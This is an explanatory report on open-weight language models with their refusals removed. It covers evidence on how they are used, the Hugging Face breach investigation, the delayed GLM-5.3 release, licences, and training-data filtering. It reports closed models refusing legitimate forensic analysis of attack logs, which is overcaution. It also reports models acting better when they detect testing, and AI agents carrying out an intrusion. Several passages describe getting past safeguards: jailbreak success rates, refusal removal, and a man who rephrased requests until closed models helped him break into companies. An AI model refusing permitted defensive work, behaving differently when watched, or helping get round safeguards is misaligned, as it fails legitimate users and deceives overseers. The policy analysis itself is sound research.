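Download counts do not show what people used a model for. The evidence on use is of three kinds. Measured evidence comes from researchers who collected many models or services by a stated method and counted how many served each purpose. Documented cases are particular uses described by an identifiable organisation or investigator. The rest is anecdote, such as an unverified boast in a chat room.

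### Researchers, companies and public bodies

Researchers who steer models usually publish the results, so their uses are the best documented. In 2025, for example, Siddique and colleagues reduced racial stereotyping in a Mistral model's answers. The same year, Anthropic switched off Claude's default of declining questions about unfamiliar people, which made it invent an answer.

Steering could also help with safety testing, where a model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested. If researchers can find a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested, they can subtract it, repeat the test and compare the answers. Worse behavior the second time would suggest that the first result overstated the model's safety, although the subtraction might also have changed something else.

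The evidence about companies is weaker, because most of it comes from the people who make the tools. IBM's examples and Goodfire's discontinued hosted service suggest that both firms expected customers to want control over style and subject, but they don't show how many customers did.

Public bodies have lawful reasons to want fewer refusals. The studies of Swiss court documents and of a model for soldiers document two cases, though both describe experiments rather than routine use. Two people interviewed by National Public Radio suggest other purposes but give no specific cases. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, mentions catching criminals and cybersecurity research, and Samuel Hunter says police may use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks.

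### The breach at Hugging Face

The best-known case of a security team needing a model that would refuse fewer requests comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into part of its systems, and autonomous AI agents then carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. Its staff first sent them to leading closed models, but the records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) names the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that they "refused a large part of that work".

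The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, on its own machines. Hugging Face says AI let it finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days. Running the model privately also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company.

An ordinary open-weight model was enough for Hugging Face, so the episode does not show that refusals need to be removed. Hugging Face does not describe its copy of GLM-5.2 as altered, and it uses the name of Z.AI's own release. The model probably worked partly because a private copy lacks the filters that surround closed models. Z.AI may also have trained it to be less strict about such requests. Hugging Face adds that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it.

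Some sellers target security teams with altered models. The start-up Abliteration AI sells access to models that don't refuse requests. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) says this helps security teams but also creates new risks of misuse.

### Sorting 17,000 models by their relatives

Lin and colleagues made the broadest measurement of purposes in a study of cybercrime. Hugging Face held about 700,000 language models in June 2024. Installing each one took at least ten minutes, so installing them all one after another would have taken more than 13 years. The researchers instead inferred which models lacked safeguards by looking at each model's related models and datasets.

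They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known models, along with 1,309 associated datasets. They drew a graph with an arrow from each model or dataset to anything people made from it. For example, someone might publish a model without mentioning refusals but list a training dataset known to contain harmful answers.

Software turned each description into a list of numbers, and a neural network updated that list using the lists of its relatives:

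h'ᵥ = Σ αᵥᵤ W hᵤ

Here hᵤ is the list for a relative u, W is a table of numbers learned in training, and αᵥᵤ is the share that u contributes to the assessment of v. The sum runs over v's relatives and v itself.

Single scores are enough to show the idea. Suppose a model with a bare description scores 0.5 for "uncensored", its base model scores 0.8 and its training dataset 0.9. If their shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the new score is

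0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.79

and the model counts as uncensored, although its own description gave no clue.

The network correctly classified 98.9% of the models that the researchers had already labelled, compared with 74.2% for a keyword search. The researchers also tested a sample of models with 55 harmful prompts. Models labelled uncensored answered without a recognised refusal 69.3% of the time, and those labelled censored did so 23.1% of the time. The "uncensored" label covers any model without safeguards, including many that never had refusals to remove.

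### What the makers advertise

Lin and colleagues next searched the descriptions of the 11,598 uncensored models for words that indicate a purpose. In a manual check of 100 models, the results were 93% accurate. A model can appear in more than one row.

| Advertised purpose | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Sexual and other adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
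| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

The researchers call all ten purposes malicious, which is too broad, because erotic fiction for adults is legal in many countries and a question about anatomy is usually harmless. We can infer very little about use from the largest category, "uncensored", because it describes how a model responds rather than what anyone wants from it. Among the more specific purposes, sex and fiction are far more common than hacking.

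These are counts of models, so a model with ten users counts as much as one with a million. They are still the best quantitative evidence about hobbyists, whose accounts are mostly anecdotes. For example, National Public Radio mentions several people on X who said they had used abliterated models to make pornography.

Some users want answers that the original developer censored. The second most-liked model in the study, r1-1776, is a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained to answer politically sensitive questions. Its 2,167 likes suggest that this aim was popular, though some users may have liked the model as a comment on Chinese censorship.

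Privacy is a plausible motive for many of the others. A model on a home computer works without the internet, and no company sees the conversation. But people do not give a reason when they download a file, so nobody can say how many want privacy, fewer refusals, or both.

### Services for customers, and forums for criminals

Lin and colleagues searched five general directories of AI products, and two that list only sexual chatbots, for services built on uncensored models. They used settings, user discussions and network traffic to identify the models behind 65 services. Of these, 52 offered at least one uncensored open-weight model. Adult role-play was available on 37, uncensored chat on 15, help with hacking or malicious code on 10, and adult storytelling on 8.

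Using two directories of sexual chatbots probably inflated the first number. Of the 52 services, 71% also offered closed models or models with their safeguards intact, so a customer of an "uncensored" service may not have been using an uncensored model.

One erotic role-play service the researchers describe had more than 14,000 active users, charged between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and renamed its uncensored models, apparently to hide where they came from. Reporters found prompts on it that involved child sexual abuse. The service banned such prompts and began removing them, but some users reworded theirs to get around the ban. The service's more expensive plans also included GPT-4, so the evidence does not show which model wrote any particular text.

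Free programs on GitHub looked more benign. Lin and colleagues reviewed 229 by hand and judged 14 (6%) malicious. 10a Labs judged a quarter of a larger, later collection malicious. The two groups used different definitions and searched at different times, so the difference is weak evidence about whether misuse has grown.

Criminals' own discussions are more direct evidence of intent. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications for erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. In the other 12, experienced users showed newcomers how to build free substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. The listings do not show whether buyers committed crimes with these tools.

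Some of these products also have lawful customers. One company trains models for offensive cybersecurity and sells access to them as a "cybersecurity co-pilot". Forum users recommend that service too, and a professional security tester could ask it the same questions as a criminal hacker.

### Cases with and without an altered model

Sellers also use "uncensored" to market chatbots. ThreatDown researchers found that a subscription chatbot promising criminals "no filters, no guardrails" was reselling Grok, a closed model, with its safeguards bypassed, according to Todd in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*. The sellers of WormGPT, an earlier criminal chatbot, said it used GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released without refusals in the first place.

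National Public Radio reports two anecdotes that involve altered models more directly, though neither describes a completed crime. Alice found an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which someone asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found a participant in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower.

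| Case | Grade of evidence | Model involved |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic role-play service | Documented case | Uncensored open-weight models, alongside GPT-4 and others |
| WormGPT | Sellers' claim | GPT-J, which never had refusals |
| Chatbot sold to criminals | Documented case | Grok, a closed model |
| Advice about scam calls | Anecdote | Heretic recommended; no evidence that anyone followed the advice |
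| Claim about Trump Tower | Anecdote | An unidentified "uncensored" AI |
| Breach at Hugging Face | Documented case | OpenAI models, according to OpenAI |

Hugging Face did not know at first which model the intruder had used. According to Fortune, OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including one not yet released, was behind the intrusion. The incident therefore belongs with AI misuse and accidents in general, as do many of the violent incidents. National Public Radio notes that people have used popular chatbots with their safeguards in place to plan mass violence. Attributing all such cases to refusal-removed models would greatly exaggerate the evidence against them.

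### The dispute over terrorism

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who study security at Coventry University, argued in 2026 that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They grant that it is easy to obtain and speeds up propaganda and research on targets. But terrorists could already study a target from a laptop, and chemical and biological weapons still require a lot of skill. Radicalisation remains a messy social process that nobody has shown a chatbot can automate. Any extra propaganda also has to compete for limited attention with the extra content everyone else is producing.

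They argue from history that experts have repeatedly feared the wrong technology. Political leaders warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and then of devastating cyberattacks, while terrorists used knives and vehicles. Terrorists tend to choose what is cheap, reliable and already available. Money and attention spent on an imagined catastrophe also can't go to ordinary counter-terrorism work.

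Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, accepts nearly all of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. He replies that if terrorists like cheap, simple and adaptable tools, a capable model with its refusals removed suits them very well. On private hardware there is no account to trace, no log, no filter and no company that can withdraw access. Hadley worries most about isolated people who radicalise themselves, because encouragement and many small pieces of help may add up for them.

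His reply identifies a real advantage of private models, but one model rarely has all the properties he combines. The most capable open-weight models are too large to run at home, and users of a hosted version would depend on an operator who could log their messages or cut off their access. A small model is private and cheap, but it is less reliable because it knows less and makes more mistakes.

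The two sides also rely on different evidence. Glazzard and his colleagues point to the lack of cases in which AI gave terrorists a new capability. Hadley cites his organisation's list of more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an assistant, connected to more than 70 deaths. The list includes all kinds of AI tools, at least 11 in total, so it does not measure the danger from refusal-removed models. It also does not show that AI made the attacks possible. Deciding between the two views would require knowing what the attackers would have done without AI, which is hard to establish even after a trial.

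Other analysts fall between them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will mostly use commercial and open-source tools and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Hudson Institute, another think tank, finds that AI only moderately worsens the more likely scenarios, but that small gains in efficiency can compound. If the effect is cumulative, whether a single spectacular attack occurs would be a poor test of which analysts were right.

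### Is a model without refusals a neutral tool?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, compares AI to a search engine. He told National Public Radio that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". On this view, the person who commits a fraud is responsible for it, and the software is no more to blame than a web browser.

He also argues that a very small number of companies decide what their models will and will not discuss, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". If governments and large firms have unrestricted models while everyone else is denied them, he expects this to "lock in power structures forever".

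The usual reply is that a neutral tool can still do more harm when everyone can get it easily. Expert criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves. Publishing the altered model, or a program that automates the removal, mainly helps people who could not, some of whom will be offenders. In Schwartz's words, people can use such a model "for great things and terrible things". The comparison with a search engine also has limits. Hunter says some altered models praise a person's plan to build a bomb, which a search engine does not do.

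This reply does not by itself justify a restriction, because wide distribution also makes altering models easier for honest users. A small security firm or a novelist may be no better at it than a petty fraudster. Whether a restriction is justified depends on how many honest and dishonest users there are, how much the altered model helps them, and how bad the worst uses are. A rare use that could kill many people might outweigh many harmless ones.

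Weidmann's argument about power is strongest where safeguards block lawful work, as in the breach at Hugging Face. The company was under attack, partly by an unreleased OpenAI model, and could not get help from the best closed models. But an open-weight model with no reported alteration solved the problem, so the case supports publishing weights more than it supports removing refusals. Removing refusals also does not give the public what the leading laboratories have, because they do not release their strongest models.

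### Why nobody knows the proportions

The question of balance needs a number that does not exist, the share of people using altered models who use them for harm. If investigators know of k harmful users, a fraction p of harmful users ever come to light, and N people use the models in total, then

harmful share = k / (p × N)

If investigators knew of 50 harmful users and had found only one in ten, there would be 500 in total. That would be 5% of users if 10,000 people used altered models, but 0.05% if a million did. Download counts are not enough to determine which share is closer to the truth, because they do not track the number of users.

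The fraction p is just as uncertain. Once a model is downloaded, its developer has no usage records to search for signs of fraud or violence, as the developer of a closed model does. Investigators learn of private misuse mainly when someone boasts about it, sells something or gets arrested, so they may miss careful offenders. Lawful use is hidden too, because Hugging Face would record identical requests if someone writing a violent novel and someone writing a threatening letter downloaded the same file.

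Surveys of how people use these models could miss misuse, because offenders have good reason to lie or not to answer. Companies that host altered models could count their customers' requests, but those customers may differ from people who run models at home, some of whom do so to keep their use private.

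## Delayed release, tiered access and licences

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can decide how much control to give up, to whom and when. It can't know at that point what share of users will misuse the model, and it can't take the weights back if the share turns out to be high.

### What control remains

Closed access keeps the weights on the developer's servers and offers the model only as a service.

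Vetted access limits that service to approved users. Anthropic chose this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and build working attacks that use them (exploits). Chmura (2026) writes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, offering it for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who are Anthropic staff, say in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that defenders in the programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

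In a delayed release, the developer keeps the weights private for a set time after the announcement. A gated download requires people to log in and accept conditions first, which an open download does not.

| Option | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Closed access | Monitor, filter, ban users, change or withdraw the model |
| Vetted partners | The same, and it knows who the users are; if partners receive the weights themselves, it has only their contracts |
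| Delay | Everything until the release date, then only what the chosen form of download allows |
| Gated download | Refuse some applicants and keep a list of the others; it has no technical control over copies |
| Open download | Publish a better version, or try to enforce the licence |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model's weights "persistent and irreversible" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

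### Two weeks in August

On 14 August 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its breach. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks of testing and strengthening because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use it in controlled environments during those two weeks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

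Z.AI said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A private copy keeps the training but not those systems. Axios reports that Z.AI acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model after release.

The Italian technology firm noze dates the release to 25 August in its review, *GLM-5.3*, while KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, dates it to 28 August in its own *GLM-5.3* (2026). The delay therefore lasted between 11 and 14 days. KIberblick says outsiders cannot judge what Z.AI achieved in that time.

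Two detailed outside assessments, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and from Anthropic, came out on 17 and 29 September, too late to affect the decision to release. Two weeks may be too short for such work. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had been out for 22 days when CAISI (2026) completed its assessment. An evaluator working at that pace would need either access before the announcement or a longer delay.

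Withholding GLM-5.3 also could not fully contain the ability that worried Z.AI. According to KIberblick, Z.AI built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and the whole improvement came from further training. Z.AI reported that this training raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, from 24.4% to 54.4%. Another well-funded team could have attempted something similar with the older weights, but it would have needed its own training tasks and a lot of computing power.

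According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.AI rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend its skill at exploiting them to grow so much. A developer may therefore discover only late in training that it has a model it would rather not publish.

### How capable is it?

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) describes ExploitBench tests by Anthropic and CAISI, whose conclusions appear to differ. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded on 4%, Mythos Preview on 6%, and GLM-5.2 on none.

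Anthropic also had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day, with a researcher spending less than an hour on the work. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. It scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best US result was 100%, and 9.4% on a related test, ExploitGym, where the best US result was 44.4%.

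CAISI's percentages are higher than Anthropic's partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial progress. If a model succeeded once in three tries, CAISI would give it full marks, whereas Anthropic would record one success and two failures. They also compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which was four months old when Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, and CAISI used the best US models available. Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 is "nearly as good as Mythos Preview" therefore roughly agrees with CAISI's finding that it is "four months behind".

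Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, a cheaper alternative, and Vonk points out that Anthropic's analysis ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. These are reasons to check Anthropic's framing, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

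In July, the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and it never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited this as a sign that "the alarm may exceed the threat". Anthropic's count of 50 complete exploits, about two months later, superseded that reassuring evidence.

### What happened to its safeguards

Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Part of this difference comes from how the models were released, because some of the techniques require control of the model. But Anthropic could also try the least effective technique on Claude through its ordinary service. It worked 64% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude, which suggests that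 GLM-5.3's safeguards are weaker.

Anthropic also made its own version of GLM-5.3 with refusal removed. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered version refused between 2% and 12%. The altered version did no worse on a test of science questions, though one test is limited evidence that its other abilities survived. The computing cost about $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do the work for about $1,200. Arditi and colleagues had tested refusal removal on models of up to 72 billion weights, and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, so size alone evidently does not protect a model.

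Vonk reports that other people put altered versions online within days of the release. The two weeks of preparation therefore ensured for at most a few days that everyone who downloaded GLM-5.3 got a model with its refusals intact.

Running the model is a bigger obstacle than altering it. The model takes up about 1,500 GB at 16 bits per weight, and KIberblick lists a heavily compressed version that still needs 217 GB. A higher-quality version, at 467 GB, just fits in the memory of a Mac that costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick argues that an attacker who could afford such hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a commercial model, so the release lowers the barrier less than the headlines suggest. But a private copy avoids the commercial provider's controls, and an attacker can rent the hardware instead of buying it.

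The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, with about 320 billion weights, is easier to run than the full model. By 2 September, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of the full model. In one of Anthropic's sessions, Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits with 20 minutes of human attention. The run would have cost $20.40 at Z.AI's prices. A developer that delays its largest model for safety has reason to test the smaller one just as carefully.

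### What the licences forbid

A licence can forbid things that the developer cannot technically prevent. The GLM-5.3 licence forbids very little. noze describes it as nearly identical to the permissive MIT licence, with explicit permission to fine-tune the model and make new versions.

The licence adds one condition, which applies to companies that sell access to models in a way that gives customers real control over the inputs or training. If such a company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any twelve consecutive months, it must pass a security review by Z.AI before any commercial use. Z.AI decides what the review involves. Companies that build the model into a product with specific features are exempt, as are those that only pass requests on to another host. Flash is under the plain MIT licence, without this condition.

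Meta and Google set much broader restrictions. The licence for Llama 3.3 lets people modify the model, but its acceptable use policy bans a long list of harmful uses and any action to "circumvent or remove" safety measures. Google's terms for Gemma 3 also allow modification but ban attempts to get around safety filters, and anyone who distributes a modified version must pass on the same restrictions. Terms can change between versions in the same family, so anyone modifying a model has to check the terms for that exact version.

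| Model | Main restrictions | Does it allow removing refusals? | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Security review for very large companies that sell access to models | Yes | Z.AI |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Keep the copyright and licence notice | Yes | Z.AI, over a missing notice |
| Llama 3.3 | Banned uses; separate permission for companies with more than 700 million monthly users | No, on a plain reading | Meta |
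| Gemma 3 | Banned uses, which also bind later recipients | Probably not | Google |

Normally, only the company that issued a licence can enforce it. Someone who loses money to a scam written with an altered Llama model could not sue for breach of Meta's terms. Meta would have to find the person who altered the model, who may be using an anonymous account in another country, and persuade a court that the terms were binding. Whether copyright protects model weights is also unsettled.

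There is no widely known lawsuit over a Llama or Gemma model altered to remove its refusals. Private warnings and takedown requests would be less visible, but the supply of altered models gives little sign that they have had much effect. FitzGerald and colleagues, for example, downloaded an altered Gemma 3 from a public site.

Z.AI's condition would be easier to enforce because it covers a few large companies that are easy to identify and have a lot to lose. Reviewing them could improve the filters that protect many customers, but would not affect private copies. A ban on removing safety measures applies more widely, but read literally, it also covers people with lawful aims, such as the Swiss researchers who altered a Llama model to process court rulings.

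### The gap between open and closed models

Withholding a model's weights can keep an ability out of general circulation if no developer with a comparable model publishes its weights. Otherwise, withholding only delays the ability's spread, and the length of the delay depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack without help and GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Breaking fully into the best known of these networks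 takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI regards the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used few networks. The networks also had no defenders or security alerts, so success on them doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. A model may stall because it can't exploit a particular flaw or because it loses track of a long plan.

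| Estimate | Open models | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber score | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

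The newer figures for GLM-5.3 are within AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, which also produced the estimate for general ability. AISI had warned that its result could not show whether open models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview brought in April. On Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it by the end of August.

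All these estimates look backwards. For a given test score,

gap = date an open model first reaches it − date a closed model first reached it

so nobody can calculate the gap until the open model has caught up. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, whose score on one measure DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. It is not obvious whether that number describes the gap in September, when the closed model appeared, or in January, when the open one did. If closed models are now improving faster than before, today's gap could be longer than the last one anyone measured.

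The method can also exaggerate the gap. The first model to reach a score may have done so by chance, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so a chance high score is more likely to come from a closed model.

### What defenders can do with the time

A delay helps if defenders find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them before attackers have the model. Suppose defenders have D days, a fix for a particular flaw takes f days to appear, and half of the remaining machines install it every h days. When the weights come out, the share of machines still exposed is

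exposed share = 0.5^((D − f) / h) if D > f, and otherwise 1

A flaw in a web browser might take 7 days to fix, after which half of the remaining machines might update each week. Delaying release by 14 days would then leave half of the machines exposed. A flaw in industrial equipment might take 60 days to fix, after which half of the remaining machines might update every 30 days. A 14-day delay would protect none of those machines, while a 150-day delay would leave an eighth of them exposed.

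These numbers are invented, and the calculation applies only to flaws that defenders find. It still shows why two weeks is mostly useful for checking a model and for fixing software that updates quickly. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview had nearly five months, about ten times as long, between its announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

The number of flaws found does not show how well defenders used this time. Axios reports Z.AI's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. Fixing that many is a great deal of work for the people responsible, some of whom are volunteers. Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for bugs, which helps maintainers who would not qualify for a vetted programme. But a fix protects only the machines whose owners install it, and publishing it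 can show attackers where the flaw was.

### Withhold the weights, or prepare for their release?

The main argument for withholding dangerous weights is that releasing them can't be undone. Z.AI cannot cut off abusive users of GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic can with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's lax safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious ...", though they grant that defenders benefit too. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave a similar warning three days after the announcement, but OpenAI competes with Z.AI. OpenAI's own models had also recently broken into Hugging Face, which shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious accident.

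In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about models that criminals can run privately than about the most capable closed model. Cybercrime involves many trades, from selling stolen access to moving money, and Saxe argues that no single task is the main bottleneck. A moderately capable private model that helps with all of them could therefore affect cybercrime more than a highly capable one that only finds security flaws. If this is right, withholding only the most capable models would leave much of the danger unaddressed, and GLM-5.2 was already public.

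Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should put their effort into defence. Writing before GLM-5.3 existed, he called keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop machine. He cites a young man in Ethiopia with no special skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man said he had permission to test the companies' security. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and each time he got his answer by rewording the request.

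The size of the gap supports Uren's prediction that the ability will spread, and the GLM-5.3 release followed within ten weeks of his article. His example is weaker support for abandoning restrictions. As he says, the models could not tell a criminal from a professional without knowing who was asking, and vetted access is designed to supply that information. The man might have found it much harder to pass an identity check than to reword a prompt. But he could have avoided the check once an open-weight model was good enough for the same work, and Uren believes one already was.

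So far there is little public evidence of the harm that critics of open release expect from GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, as saying that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time in which to plan an attack, discover it and trace it to a particular model. Investigators can sometimes trace an attack. Axios mentions that researchers had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But when an attacker runs a private copy of a model, investigators have no provider's logs to examine.

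Defence-first policies are worth having whichever side is right, because they also protect against closed models and human hackers. In practice, the two sides disagree about whether a few months' head start justifies denying the model to honest users in the meantime. A large software company in a vetted programme benefits from the head start and loses little from the delay, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not get access to the restricted model or have time to act on what others find with it.

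## Training models to withstand later modification

Nobody can enforce a licence on every private copy of a model, and a delay such as Z.AI's two weeks with GLM-5.3 ends when the weights come out. But before releasing the weights, the developer can train the model without dangerous knowledge, or keep the knowledge and try to make the safeguards hard to remove.

Removing a model's refusals adds no knowledge. If its training text contained nothing about making a certain poison, the altered model will give instructions when asked, but they will be guesswork unless it can infer the process from related chemistry.

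People can supply a model's missing knowledge later. Further training on texts about the poison would add the facts to the weights, much as the original training would have. A user could also paste documents into the prompt or connect the model to a search tool. In each case, someone has to find the right material first, and a person who has found it needs the model less. The model could still save that person time by explaining a difficult paper.

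### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model can stay ignorant of a subject after its release. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. Software searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in.
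2. A small classifier, which had learned partly from examples that experts labelled, read the remaining documents and removed those it judged to be about the dangerous subject.

The second stage keeps harmless biology documents that contain words on the list. It took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The researchers used it only in the final phase of training, and only for one version, where it reduced the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%. In the main phase, they filtered documents with the word list alone.

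The researchers measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder format in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. They showed no measurable loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology.

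The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models substantially resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. They still lacked the knowledge after further training on unrelated text, which a company might do with no harmful intent.

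The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to do this could train for longer at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. The harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and text containing real weapons knowledge should be harder to obtain. But they don't know how much the success of the training depends on the quality of the text.

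The filtered models still answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, and no defence in the study withstood further training combined with supplied documents. The models were also small, weak for their size and not trained to chat, so filtering may have side effects in a leading model that it did not have in these.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for habits. Models trained without toxic text were not consistently harder to make toxic or compliant. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts come from a few documents, whereas a model can learn habits such as rudeness or obedience without precise knowledge. If so, filtering can limit what an altered model knows about weapons, but it can't stop the model from writing threats or insults.

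Removing only part of the material may achieve little. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous content and also roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. With refusals removed, the two models did about equally well on biology. Because the models differed in other ways, this is weak evidence about halving the data and even weaker evidence about the near-total removal that O'Brien and colleagues attempted.

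### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot applied a narrower version of filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 before publishing the weights in November. During development, the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced this to security material in two later stages of training and removed it from both, while keeping general coding tasks. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

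Moonshot measured the effect on its own test, in which a model has three attempts to turn a recently disclosed flaw, in software such as the Linux kernel, into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
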